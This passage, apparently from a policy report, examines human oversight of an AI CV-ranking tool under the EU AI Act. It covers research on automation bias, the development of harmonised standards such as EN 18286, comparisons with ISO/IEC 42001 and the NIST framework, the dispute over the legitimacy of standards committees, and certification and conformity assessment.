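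To measure these figures, the employer needs a way to tell which rankings are wrong. It can draw a random sample of applications from the whole ranking and have two experienced recruiters judge each CV without seeing the score, with a third to settle disagreements. It then compares both the tool's ranking and the decision after review with the recruiters' verdict. That verdict is still an opinion and can contain prejudices all three share. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, recommends randomised experiments that compare people working alone with people who see the AI's prediction, with or without reasons. It also recommends that these experiments record decision times and the severity of errors.

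With only 47 changes, chance alone would often produce a difference of seven between the numbers of good and bad ones. The employer would need about 4,000 rankings with the same pattern to be reasonably confident that the review did harm. Collecting that many would take the employer two years, but a vendor with many customers could do it in weeks.

### What studies of oversight have found

The best-known critique is Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other texts from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He then compared what people are expected to do under these texts with research on what they do.

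He argued that adding a token human reviewer is enough to avoid restrictions on solely automated decisions, and that human discretion often does harm. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode risk scores that favoured release, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. London police judged a face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The usual proposals for making oversight meaningful worked little better, since explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice and training does not eliminate automation bias.

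Green also argues that oversight makes bad systems acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green replied that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and has to be good enough to justify its influence if it does. He would require public agencies, before using an algorithm, to justify in writing why it suits the decision, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain approval after public review. He is criticising the reliance on people to check individual decisions, and his remedy amounts to stronger human command over whether a system is used at all.

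His evidence is mixed. He cites a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Many experiments on automation bias also used online workers with no stake in the task. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks that fitted their work, and studies that did find the bias under similar conditions saw much weaker signs of it.

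The largest experiment close to the CV-ranking case did use professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. They then used the results to train a "generic" AI and a "fair" AI. The generic AI took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair AI used neither characteristic.

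Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the person they picked had done well. The researchers gave 474 of them the fair AI, 477 the generic AI and 460 no AI. They told the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI they had slightly favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men and disadvantaged Italians. The fair AI did not remove the bias over nationality. The professionals often overruled the AI, but not in the cases that would have cancelled its bias. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its advice.

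Adding up numbers is a poor substitute for a real job, and nobody's career depended on the choices. But the participants knew more about the AI's bias than most recruiters ever will, and warning them about it did not protect the applicants.

Other recent experiments suggest that over-reliance varies a great deal with the task. In an experiment described in *BiasLab* (2026), people chose applicants of different races equally often when deciding alone, but followed a racially biased AI up to 90% of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

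In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of cases correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model's help. But when a doctor was right and the model wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 92% of the time if the model cited no supporting source, and only 35% of the time if it did. Citations also made doctors more willing to accept correct advice. A similar effect is likely if the vendor's tool displays reasons for each score.

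Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they changed their estimate to the AI's side of a key threshold 67 times. These changes corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. This balance depends partly on how often the AI in the experiment is wrong, so neither medical result applies directly to recruitment.

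The best evidence in favour of oversight comes from real recruiting. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, a Danish job portal where Kaya works. For each vacancy an AI suggested 100 people, and recruiters could use the list or skip it. Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted, so 1 means equal treatment. In searches where recruiters looked at the list, automatically contacting the AI's top suggestions would have given 0.71. The recruiters' actual choices from the list gave 0.79, and adding the people they later found through their own searches raised the ratio to 0.85. For recruiters who skipped the list, the ratio was 0.81.

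Recruiters decided when to use the list, so the vacancies in the two groups may differ, and the ratio does not show whether the people contacted were suitable. Even so, the recruiters clearly narrowed the gap that the AI would have left. They worked under better conditions than the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. They could search more than 180,000 CVs themselves, the system hid names and photographs, and candidates' replies gave them some idea of how well they had chosen.

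### Six conditions and how to test them

Oversight is more likely to help when the overseer is competent, has enough time and authority, knows things the system doesn't, gets feedback on her errors, and has no reason to fear disagreeing. The employer can test each of these conditions.

| Condition | How it fails with the CV-ranking tool | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information the tool lacks | The recruiter sees only the score and the CV that produced it | Give a random half of recruiters the cover letters too, and compare how many of their changes are right |
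| Time | She has 200 CVs to check in an hour | Vary the time per CV at random, and count both the errors and their size |
| Competence | She can't tell a good warehouse applicant from a poor one | Have her judge old CVs without scores, and compare her with experienced colleagues |
| Authority | Her manager has to approve every change | Follow a sample of her changes, and count how many reached the interview list |
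| No penalty | Her bonus depends on speed, or on agreeing with the tool | Compare the appraisals of recruiters who often and seldom disagree, and survey them anonymously |
| Feedback | She never learns what became of the people she rejected | Send a random half of recruiters monthly results, and see whether they improve |

Information is probably the hardest condition to meet. Employers buy such a tool because it processes CVs faster or better than their staff, so a recruiter who sees only the same CV may well be worse at the task than the tool she is checking. Trials summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026) found that doctors working with the language model GPT-4 did not automatically do better than GPT-4 alone. Even a reviewer who knows more than the tool may change its decisions for the worse. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a study of 15 service firms in which managers who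 made more exceptions to a job test's advice tended to end up with worse hires. Phoning an applicant about the gap in her CV is more promising than rereading the CV.

Time pressure did not make the pathologists follow wrong advice more often, but it made their mistakes larger, which a simple error count would miss. Effort also affects whether people overrule a tool, so agreeing and overruling should take the same number of clicks. Some agencies require a written reason only when staff overrule an algorithm, which makes agreeing easier. The employer could instead ask for a one-sentence reason in both cases.

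It can help to have the recruiter record her own judgement before she sees the score, and Green counts this among the more promising ideas. But she then has to read every CV in full, so the employer may want to use the method only for doubtful rankings and a random sample of the others.

Employers can easily give staff formal authority to overrule an AI, but staff need some courage to use it against the employer's wishes. The 13 professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed afterwards saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI, and for feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. For the CV-ranking tool, a usable rule might be to ignore the score if the applicant explains a gap, has a foreign qualification or is changing occupation.

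For each vacancy, the employer could interview a few randomly chosen applicants from below the tool's cut-off. Over a year, recruiters and the vendor would learn what kind of applicant the tool misses.

### Dignity and accountability without better accuracy

Defenders of oversight can accept all this and still want a person involved. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, links oversight to accountability, empathy and freedom from discrimination. On this view, an employer owes a rejected applicant the attention of someone who can understand why she spent four years caring for her father, even if that person is no more accurate than the tool. For similar reasons, courts hear defendants before sentencing them, and few people would abolish these hearings if a study found that they did not change the error rate.

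This argument justifies a review on request by a person who reads the CV, can change the result and explains the decision. It may even justify accepting seven extra errors in 1,000, provided the employer admits this. But an applicant who loses an interview because a reviewer wrongly overruled the tool also has a complaint, and a prejudiced recruiter's review does little for an applicant's dignity, even if it is careful.

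The argument cannot justify a five-second glance at an application, which gives the applicant neither an accurate decision nor consideration. It also cannot justify an employer using a tool that ranks carers low, or claiming in its impact assessment that a reviewer will prevent discrimination. That claim is about results, so the employer has to support it with measurements.

Accountability requires that the person who answers for an outcome understood the system and could influence it. Green warns that oversight often puts the blame on the wrong person. After a false face recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the companies behind the system and the city's police chief all blamed the investigators. The investigators had done poor work, but the chief had chosen to use a system that he himself said was wrong 96% of the time. If the employer wants oversight to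 provide accountability, the manager who chose the CV-ranking tool and can withdraw it should answer for it, not a recruiter who has three minutes per CV and could not choose the tool and cannot withdraw it.

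## Choosing and applying standards

The AI Act largely leaves details to standards, such as how accurate a CV-ranking tool must be and how to test human oversight of it. Following the right standard gives a vendor a legal advantage, but a vendor that follows the wrong one may spend a year writing procedures that do not cover what an inspector asks about.

### How a harmonised standard comes about

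The EU has worked this way since 1985, when it began to limit product laws to "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to European standards. The European Commission described the process for AI in a reply of February 2026 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the three recognised European standards organisations. For the AI Act it chose CEN and CENELEC, private associations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN.
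2. A joint committee of the two, JTC 21, drafts the text. National bodies appoint its experts. Commission officials attend to explain the law and comment on drafts, but they neither write the text nor vote.
3. Anyone can comment on the finished draft through the national bodies, in a public enquiry.
4. The national bodies vote, and CEN and CENELEC ratify the standard.
5. The Commission assesses the standard against the Act and its own request.
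6. If it is satisfied, it adopts a decision that cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

The Commission assesses standards using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard's wording has to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and different people who run the same test should get the same result. "Test the tool on suitable CVs" would fail on both counts, because each vendor would choose its own CVs.

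Citation creates the presumption of conformity, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as a shift in the burden of proof. An inspector who doubts the vendor's procedures must show that they fall short. An annex to each cited standard lists which clauses correspond to which parts of the Act, and the presumption covers only those parts. The vendor may comply without following the standard, but it must then show for itself that it meets the Act's requirements.

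If a member state or the European Parliament formally objects that a standard falls short of the law, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation.

### The delay

The Commission made its request on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act, so the committee began work on standards for a law whose text kept changing. The Commission replaced the request in 2025 with one that matched the final version.

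JTC 21 missed its first deadline, in April 2025, and then a second in August. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, reported that by then CEN and CENELEC expected to adopt the standards in 2026. Some of the trouble was already visible in February 2025, two months before the first deadline, when about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts. They found basic problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered.

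Companies feared they would have no time to apply the standards. *Making digital regulation work*, a study based on interviews with 23 European AI providers, estimated that implementing a single standard takes six to twelve months, and CEN and CENELEC were considering about 35. Bitkom's *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, a position paper by the German digital industry association, asked for 24 more months. The amendment gave recruitment tools sixteen more months, and in it the European Union's legislators acknowledged that the late standards had helped make compliance more burdensome than expected.

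EN 18286:2026, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) also describes it as the first. The process took almost three years and five months from request to citation.

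The Commission appears not to have cited a second standard for the AI Act by early December 2026. Its request covers nine other areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. The vendor would be unwise to wait for the standards on these areas, because if the Commission cites the one on data in July 2027, the vendor will have five months before its duties begin, less than the shortest implementation time in the interviews.

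### What EN 18286, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework ask for

EN 18286 adds detail to Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. Providers must have written procedures for designing and testing the AI system, managing data, monitoring the product after sale, reporting serious incidents and dealing with authorities, among other things. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard sets requirements and gives guidance for providers in any sector.

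For the CV-ranking tool, such a procedure might state who tests each new version, on which CVs, who signs the results, and how an employer's complaint reaches the engineers. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, and according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the standard gives consumers "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". It may do so, but applicants would benefit only indirectly. Good procedures make the vendor more likely to discover that its tool ranks carers low, but they do not determine what ranking would be too low.

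ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is for any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI. It requires top management to adopt an AI policy and set objectives. The organisation must then assign roles, assess risks, study the possible effects of its systems on individuals and society, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An annex contains 38 controls on matters such as data quality and suppliers. The organisation selects the ones it needs and explains in writing why it left out the rest.

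The AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is free and voluntary. It groups the work into four functions, which the employer in the running example could use as follows:

- Govern: it decides who answers for the tool and who can switch it off.
- Map: it records what the tool is for and whom it affects, including the 1,500 applicants a year whose CVs nobody reads.
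- Measure: it has a recruiter read a random hundred of those CVs and counts the good applicants among them.
- Manage: it decides whether that number is tolerable and changes the process if it is not.

NIST leaves the tolerable number to the user.

| | EN 18286 | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meant for | Providers of AI systems | Organisations that develop, supply or use AI | Organisations that develop or use AI |
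| Main demand | Procedures for the duties in Article 17 | A management system with controls the organisation selects | A continuing cycle of finding, measuring and treating risks |
| Whom it protects | People the system could harm | First the organisation, which must also consider effects on others | People, organisations and society, in a balance the user chooses |
| Effect under the AI Act | Presumption of conformity with the parts of Article 17 it covers | None | None |

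Documents that have no effect under the AI Act can still matter in court elsewhere. For example, under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can defend itself by showing that it substantially complied with NIST's guidance for generative AI or another recognised framework. A contract can also make any of the three binding between the vendor and the employer.

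### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not establish compliance with the AI Act

Many companies hoped that ISO/IEC 42001 would also serve as the European standard, because JTC 21 had no drafts yet. In May 2024 the Commission's AI Office indicated that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully fit the final Act, as Adam Leon Smith recounts in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission later ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in the meaning of "risk" and the purpose of the management system.

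ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation manages to reach its own objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, combined with the severity of that harm. Suppose the vendor knows that its tool ranks carers low. As a business risk, this might be a 2% chance that a newspaper finds out and the vendor loses a €200,000 contract. The vendor could reasonably accept that expected loss of €4,000. Under the Act, the harm to the carers counts in full even if no newspaper finds out. ISO/IEC 42001 does require the vendor to study effects on individuals, so a conscientious company would find the problem under either document, but a less conscientious one has more freedom under ISO/IEC 42001 to accept the problem.

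The standards also differ from Article 17 in content. *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, compares the article with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. Neither standard covers a strategy for complying with the Act, reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 has controls for data, but an organisation can leave them out. The Act requires providers to monitor their products after sale, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to evaluate their own performance. BSI has a commercial interest in a new standard, but its comparison agrees with the Commission's ruling and anyone can check it against Article 17.

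A company earns an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate through an outside audit of its management system. The certificate is evidence that the company's management is orderly, but not that a particular product is lawful. Following EN 18286 does not show that a product is lawful either, because the standard addresses Article 17, which is only one of the provider's duties. A vendor could follow every clause, test each version on schedule, file the results and still sell a tool that breaks the Act's rules on data or accuracy.

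A vendor that already has clear roles, controlled documents and internal audits from its ISO/IEC 42001 work can reuse them for EN 18286 and add what is missing.

### A rule for choosing

An organisation can choose a standard based on who has to accept the result. If a regulator does, the organisation should use the cited standard for each duty that has one and work from the text of the law for the others. If customers want assurance about how the company is run, ISO/IEC 42001 is the natural choice, because they can ask for the certificate. If only the organisation itself needs to be convinced, it can use NIST's framework, which is free and creates no obligations. In all three cases, the organisation still needs tests of the actual system.

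The vendor has to satisfy a regulator, so it starts with EN 18286. For data, oversight and accuracy, it reads the Act, borrows from JTC 21's drafts where they are clear, and records why it chose each test. If a later standard differs, the vendor can use that record to see what to change. The vendor should pursue an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate only if enough customers ask for one. If five employers make it a condition of contracts worth €8,000 a year each, the certificate brings in at most €40,000 a year, which may not cover the staff time.

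EN 18286 is for providers, and the Commission's request doesn't cover the duties of deployers such as the employer, so no harmonised standard is coming on how the employer should supervise its recruiters. With ten vacancies a year, it hardly needs a certified management system either. It can work through NIST's four functions in a few days and check the result against its own duties in the Act. Its contract with the vendor should require compliance with EN 18286 and, separately, test results by age and sex for the kind of jobs it fills. If the employer later sells the tool to other firms under its own name, it becomes a provider and has to choose its standards again on that basis.

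### Why AI is hard to standardise

Different laboratories can drop the same model of bicycle helmet from a fixed height onto an anvil, measure the shock and get nearly the same figure. There is no equally settled test for a CV-ranking tool. The result depends on which CVs the tester uses, which jobs they are for and which version of the tool is running, and an update can invalidate earlier results. Experts also disagree about what to measure, for example whether a good explanation should match the software's inner workings or help an applicant correct a mistake. The Commission's checklist requires reproducible tests, which the committee still has to develop for parts of AI.

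The acceptable error also depends on the use. Customers of a music service can skip the song if it recommends the wrong one one time in twenty, but patients may die if a hospital's software misses one tumour in twenty. Even with the same CV-ranking tool, wrongly placing 5% of good applicants below the cut-off does little harm if a recruiter reads those CVs anyway, and a good deal if nobody does. A standard for AI in every sector therefore cannot set one error limit for everybody, but if it sets no limit, each company decides for itself what error is acceptable.

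Rights are harder still to express as numbers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for warehouse jobs that require a forklift licence, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women have one. A tool that selects exactly the licence holders makes no mistakes, but it selects women half as often as men. To select 30 of each, it would have to reject 10 men with a licence and accept 10 women without one. An engineer can calculate the error rate and the gap between the sexes, but she cannot calculate which one the employer ought to reduce.

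Under EU discrimination law, a requirement that puts women at a particular disadvantage is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The law sets no threshold for this. A court would ask whether the job needs the licence on the first day or whether the employer could train people in a week, which can't be determined from selection rates.

A committee can respond by standardising the procedure. It could require the vendor to measure and publish both the errors and the gap, and to record who judged them acceptable and why. Inspectors can check all of that, but the vendor still decides what is acceptable. To prevent this, the committee has to set a numerical limit in the standard, which means making the judgement itself.

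### The dispute over legitimacy

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to giving standards committees this role. They expected much of the real rule-making to happen in standardisation. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. Industry dominates their work, and consumer groups and trade unions lack the money and votes to counter it. The Act's design strengthens the objection. As *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out, lawmakers modelled the Act on product safety rules rather than on earlier digital laws such as the GDPR, so committees that are good at setting physical requirements, such as the strength of a ladder, now also deal with discrimination.

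The EU's Court of Justice has made the standards more public without changing who writes them. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), it treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (March 2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to them. An applicant's lawyer can therefore obtain a standard once the Commission has cited it, but neither judgment settled whether the lawyer can find out who wrote it.

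Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained of missing minutes and participant lists. The European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency was a key principle of standards organisations and part of their code of conduct. In July 2025 the group took its complaint to the Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests.

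In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process in detail. Seven of its officials followed JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office. But it rejected most of the demands:

- Drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, because a standard has no legal effect before citation. Disclosing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.
- The Commission did not know the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each of them.
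- Rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, would shut out the AI companies whose expertise the committee needs.
- Industry does not have a majority. In a questionnaire from March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

The argument about legal effect is correct, but people want the drafts because comments are most useful before a standard is finished. The public enquiry allows comments only once the committee has settled on a text. The argument about conflicts of interest is a good reason not to exclude industry experts, but it doesn't justify hiding who employs them. An engineer could state that she works for a hiring-software company and keep her seat. The questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login, and "independents"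 might include consultants with industry clients, which is the kind of tie the complainant wanted to find out about.

The Commission had stronger evidence that other groups take part. A small-business association leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a task group on inclusiveness. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), about 200 people from 22 European countries, including representatives of consumers, unions and small firms, registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. The EU gives the four recognised organisations for small business, consumers, workers and the environment a combined €4.2 million or so a year for work on standards of every kind. The Commission acknowledged that long procedures,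 costs and a lack of skills still hold these organisations back, and that the environmental organisation mostly monitors the work on AI.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was only partly satisfied. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require disclosing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission could use to demand more openness.

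Her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. But she stressed that transparency matters when designing measures so important to EU law, and made non-binding suggestions for how the Commission could encourage it. Two days later she published the request in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

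The decision clears the Commission of mismanaging the system. It does not address Veale and Borgesius's objection, which is to the system itself and would stand even if JTC 21 published all its minutes.

Defenders of standards reply that somebody has to write the details, and few officials know how to test a ranking model. The people who do mostly work for companies or universities. A shared test also lets buyers compare products. If three vendors each measure bias in their own way, an employer learns little from three good results, but it can rank them if all three use the same method on similar CVs. Shared tests also reduce paperwork. If 300 employers each send a vendor a different questionnaire every year, and each questionnaire takes ten hours to answer, the vendor spends 3,000 hours a year answering them. One test report that all the employers accept might take 200 hours.

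These advantages explain why companies want standards, but most would remain if a public body wrote the standards. Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission issue its own "common specifications" if harmonised standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved deficient. However, one government can redirect a public body more easily than a private committee. In July 2025, for example, the US government's AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's framework.

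It would be better if JTC 21 chose the methods of measurement, and legislators, courts and equality bodies decided questions such as how large a gap between men and women is tolerable. The line between the two is not always clear, because the choice of what to measure already favours some answers. But the committee could at least mark where its experts made value judgements, so that others can dispute them.

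In October 2026 the European Commission proposed changes to the whole European standards system to make it faster and give smaller companies more say (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). The second aim works against the first, because every new participant brings comments that the committee has to resolve. Publishing the committee members' affiliations, by contrast, would take hardly any time.

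## Certifying a system or an organisation

Following a standard reassures outsiders only if they have reason to believe the company follows it, and a certificate is meant to give them that reason. For AI, buyers mostly ask about ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems.

### An ISO/IEC 42001 certification from start to finish

Suppose the vendor of the CV-ranking tool has 40 employees, 12 of whom build, test or run the software. It first chooses the scope, meaning the activities and sites that the certificate will cover. The scope could include the whole company or only those 12, which would leave out the support staff who receive employers' complaints. The narrower scope is cheaper to certify but less useful to a buyer. The vendor then compares its practices with the standard, fixes those that fall short and applies for certification.

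To decide how long to spend on a certification, NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, starts from the number of employees involved in the AI life cycle. It then adjusts the time for the complexity of the systems, sensitive uses and reliance on other companies' technology, so a hiring tool would probably need more time than a spelling checker.

The audit has two stages. In Stage 1, the auditors check whether the vendor is ready by reviewing documents that cover the scope, the evidence of management's commitment and the planned controls. They might find that the vendor has left out the control on data quality because "our supplier handles it", and ask how the vendor knows that.

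In Stage 2, usually on site, auditors check whether staff follow the documented procedures. The vendor might require signed test results, broken down by age and sex, before each release. An auditor picks five of last year's twenty releases and finds one without a signature, which an engineer had rushed out to fix a crash. This kind of sampling misses some lapses. If four of the twenty releases lacked a signature, a random sample of five would include none of them 28% of the time.

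The vendor then has to test the unsigned release and remove the cause, perhaps by making its release software reject any version without a signature. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, a fault is major if it puts the effectiveness of the whole management system in doubt, and otherwise minor. The certifier can accept a plan for correcting a minor fault, but it has to check that the correction of a major one works. If it can't do so within six months of Stage 2, it repeats that stage.

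Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year and a full reassessment before it expires. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its certificate in November 2024 and completed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

### Who checks the certifier

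A certification body may legally work without accreditation, so buyers should check that a certificate names an accreditation body as well as the certifier. Each EU member state appoints a single national accreditation body. NABCB (2026), India's accreditation body, describes its assessments of certifiers as a review of documents, on-site visits and continuing surveillance, much as certifiers assess their own clients. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another under an international recognition arrangement, so that a certificate from one country is recognised in others.

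An accreditation body assesses a management-system certifier against ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers competence, impartiality and consistency. For example, a certifier may not advise a client on building its management system and then certify the result. Since July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has supplemented this standard with requirements for auditing AI management systems (ISO, 2025). An auditor who knows factories well might accept a test of the CV-ranking tool on the same CVs the vendor used to train it. The new standard is meant to ensure that certifiers have people who would recognise this as a flaw and object to it.

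For about nineteen months after ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, certifiers sold certificates without a specific standard for their own competence in AI. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) sets out the timeline. The American accreditation body ANAB, for instance, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, when only more general rules were available. Buyers have less reason to assume that an early certificate reflects a good audit, although it may.

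Some places still have few accredited certifiers. The accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand had accredited only four for this standard by September 2026, according to *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026).

### How to read a certificate

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a management system within a stated scope, and does not show that a model is safe or fair. ISO/IEC 17021-1 therefore bars certifiers from letting clients put the certification mark on a product or its packaging in a way that suggests the product is certified. Product certification is a separate activity with its own standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17065.

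The scope of a certificate is the easiest part to misread. The AWS certificate covered four named services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. An employer whose hiring tool runs on another Amazon service learns little from it. Even if the tool runs on Bedrock, the certificate doesn't cover what the vendor built on top.

Tesseract Academy recommends that buyers ask a supplier for three things together. The first is the certificate number, because the international database of certificates doesn't let users list those a given certifier has issued. The second is the names of the certifier and its accreditation body, with the date the certifier was accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 specifically, since accreditation for another standard does not carry over. The third is the statement of applicability, in which the supplier explains its choice of controls. Tesseract sells checks of such claims,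 so it gains from buyers' doubts, but these requests cost nothing and any honest supplier can answer them.

The answers can be awkward to check. In August 2026 Tesseract searched the public register of UKAS, the British accreditation body, and found no entry mentioning ISO/IEC 42001, although BSI had announced its UKAS accreditation for that standard nine months earlier. UKAS's *Celebrating a new milestone in responsible AI assurance* directs readers to a list they can browse by category. A buyer whose search finds nothing should try that list before accusing a certifier of falsely claiming accreditation.

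### When a provider may assess itself under the AI Act

None of this replaces the AI Act's conformity assessment, which concerns a particular high-risk system. BSI, for example, was already accredited to certify against ISO/IEC 42001 but had to undergo a separate evaluation to become a notified body.

Article 43 of the Act determines who carries out the assessment.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
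|---|---|
| Tools for recruitment, education, credit and the other uses in Annex III, except biometrics | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law specifies, often a notified body |

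Providers of biometric systems cannot yet exercise their choice, because the standards for the system itself are still missing. Until those standards exist, a notified body must assess these systems. If the police or immigration authorities are to use the system, a public supervisory authority assesses it instead.

The vendor of the CV-ranking tool assesses itself. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, compares its technical documentation with the legal requirements, and checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking, registers the tool in an EU database and keeps the papers for ten years. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. No outsider has to check the assessment before the first sale, so the CE marking does not show employers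 that an authority has approved the tool. An authority can demand the file later.

A notified body would examine the same quality system and documentation, but with wider powers. It can inspect the training and test data, demand further tests, and run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it.

The legislators explained in the Act's preamble that outside assessment should be limited, at least at first, because existing certifiers had experience mainly with product safety. This was a reasonable concern in 2024, when hardly anyone could have examined thousands of AI systems. The Commission may later extend outside assessment to recruitment tools and other Annex III uses. There would be a good case for including recruitment tools, because job applicants suffer the consequences of a careless self-assessment and cannot see the assessment file.

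### What it costs and how many companies do it

The European Commission's impact assessment of April 2021, published with its draft of the Act, estimated the costs for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. The provider would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verifying compliance, for a total of €9,000 to €14,500, or 5% to 9% of the system's value. A provider with 300 customers could recover this by charging each of them €30 to €48 once. A company using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

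A company that lacks a quality management system faces a much larger bill. The study for the Commission by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies estimated that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000 and maintaining it costs €71,400 a year. A start-up with five customers paying €8,000 each earns less than the maintenance alone costs. Both estimates predate the final Act and its standards, so their orders of magnitude are more reliable than the exact figures. They suggest that the burden depends less on the individual tool than on whether the company already has such a system, and that it is heaviest for small newcomers.

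Voluntary certification is a large industry. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), which counts certificates from accredited bodies worldwide, reports more than 3.28 million valid certificates at the end of 2025. ISO 9001, on quality management, accounted for 1,611,729 and ISO 14001, on environmental management, for 739,390. That edition was the first to include ISO/IEC 42001. Certificates of this type have been in use for decades, and researchers have studied what they achieve.

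### Why a certificate can lower the odds

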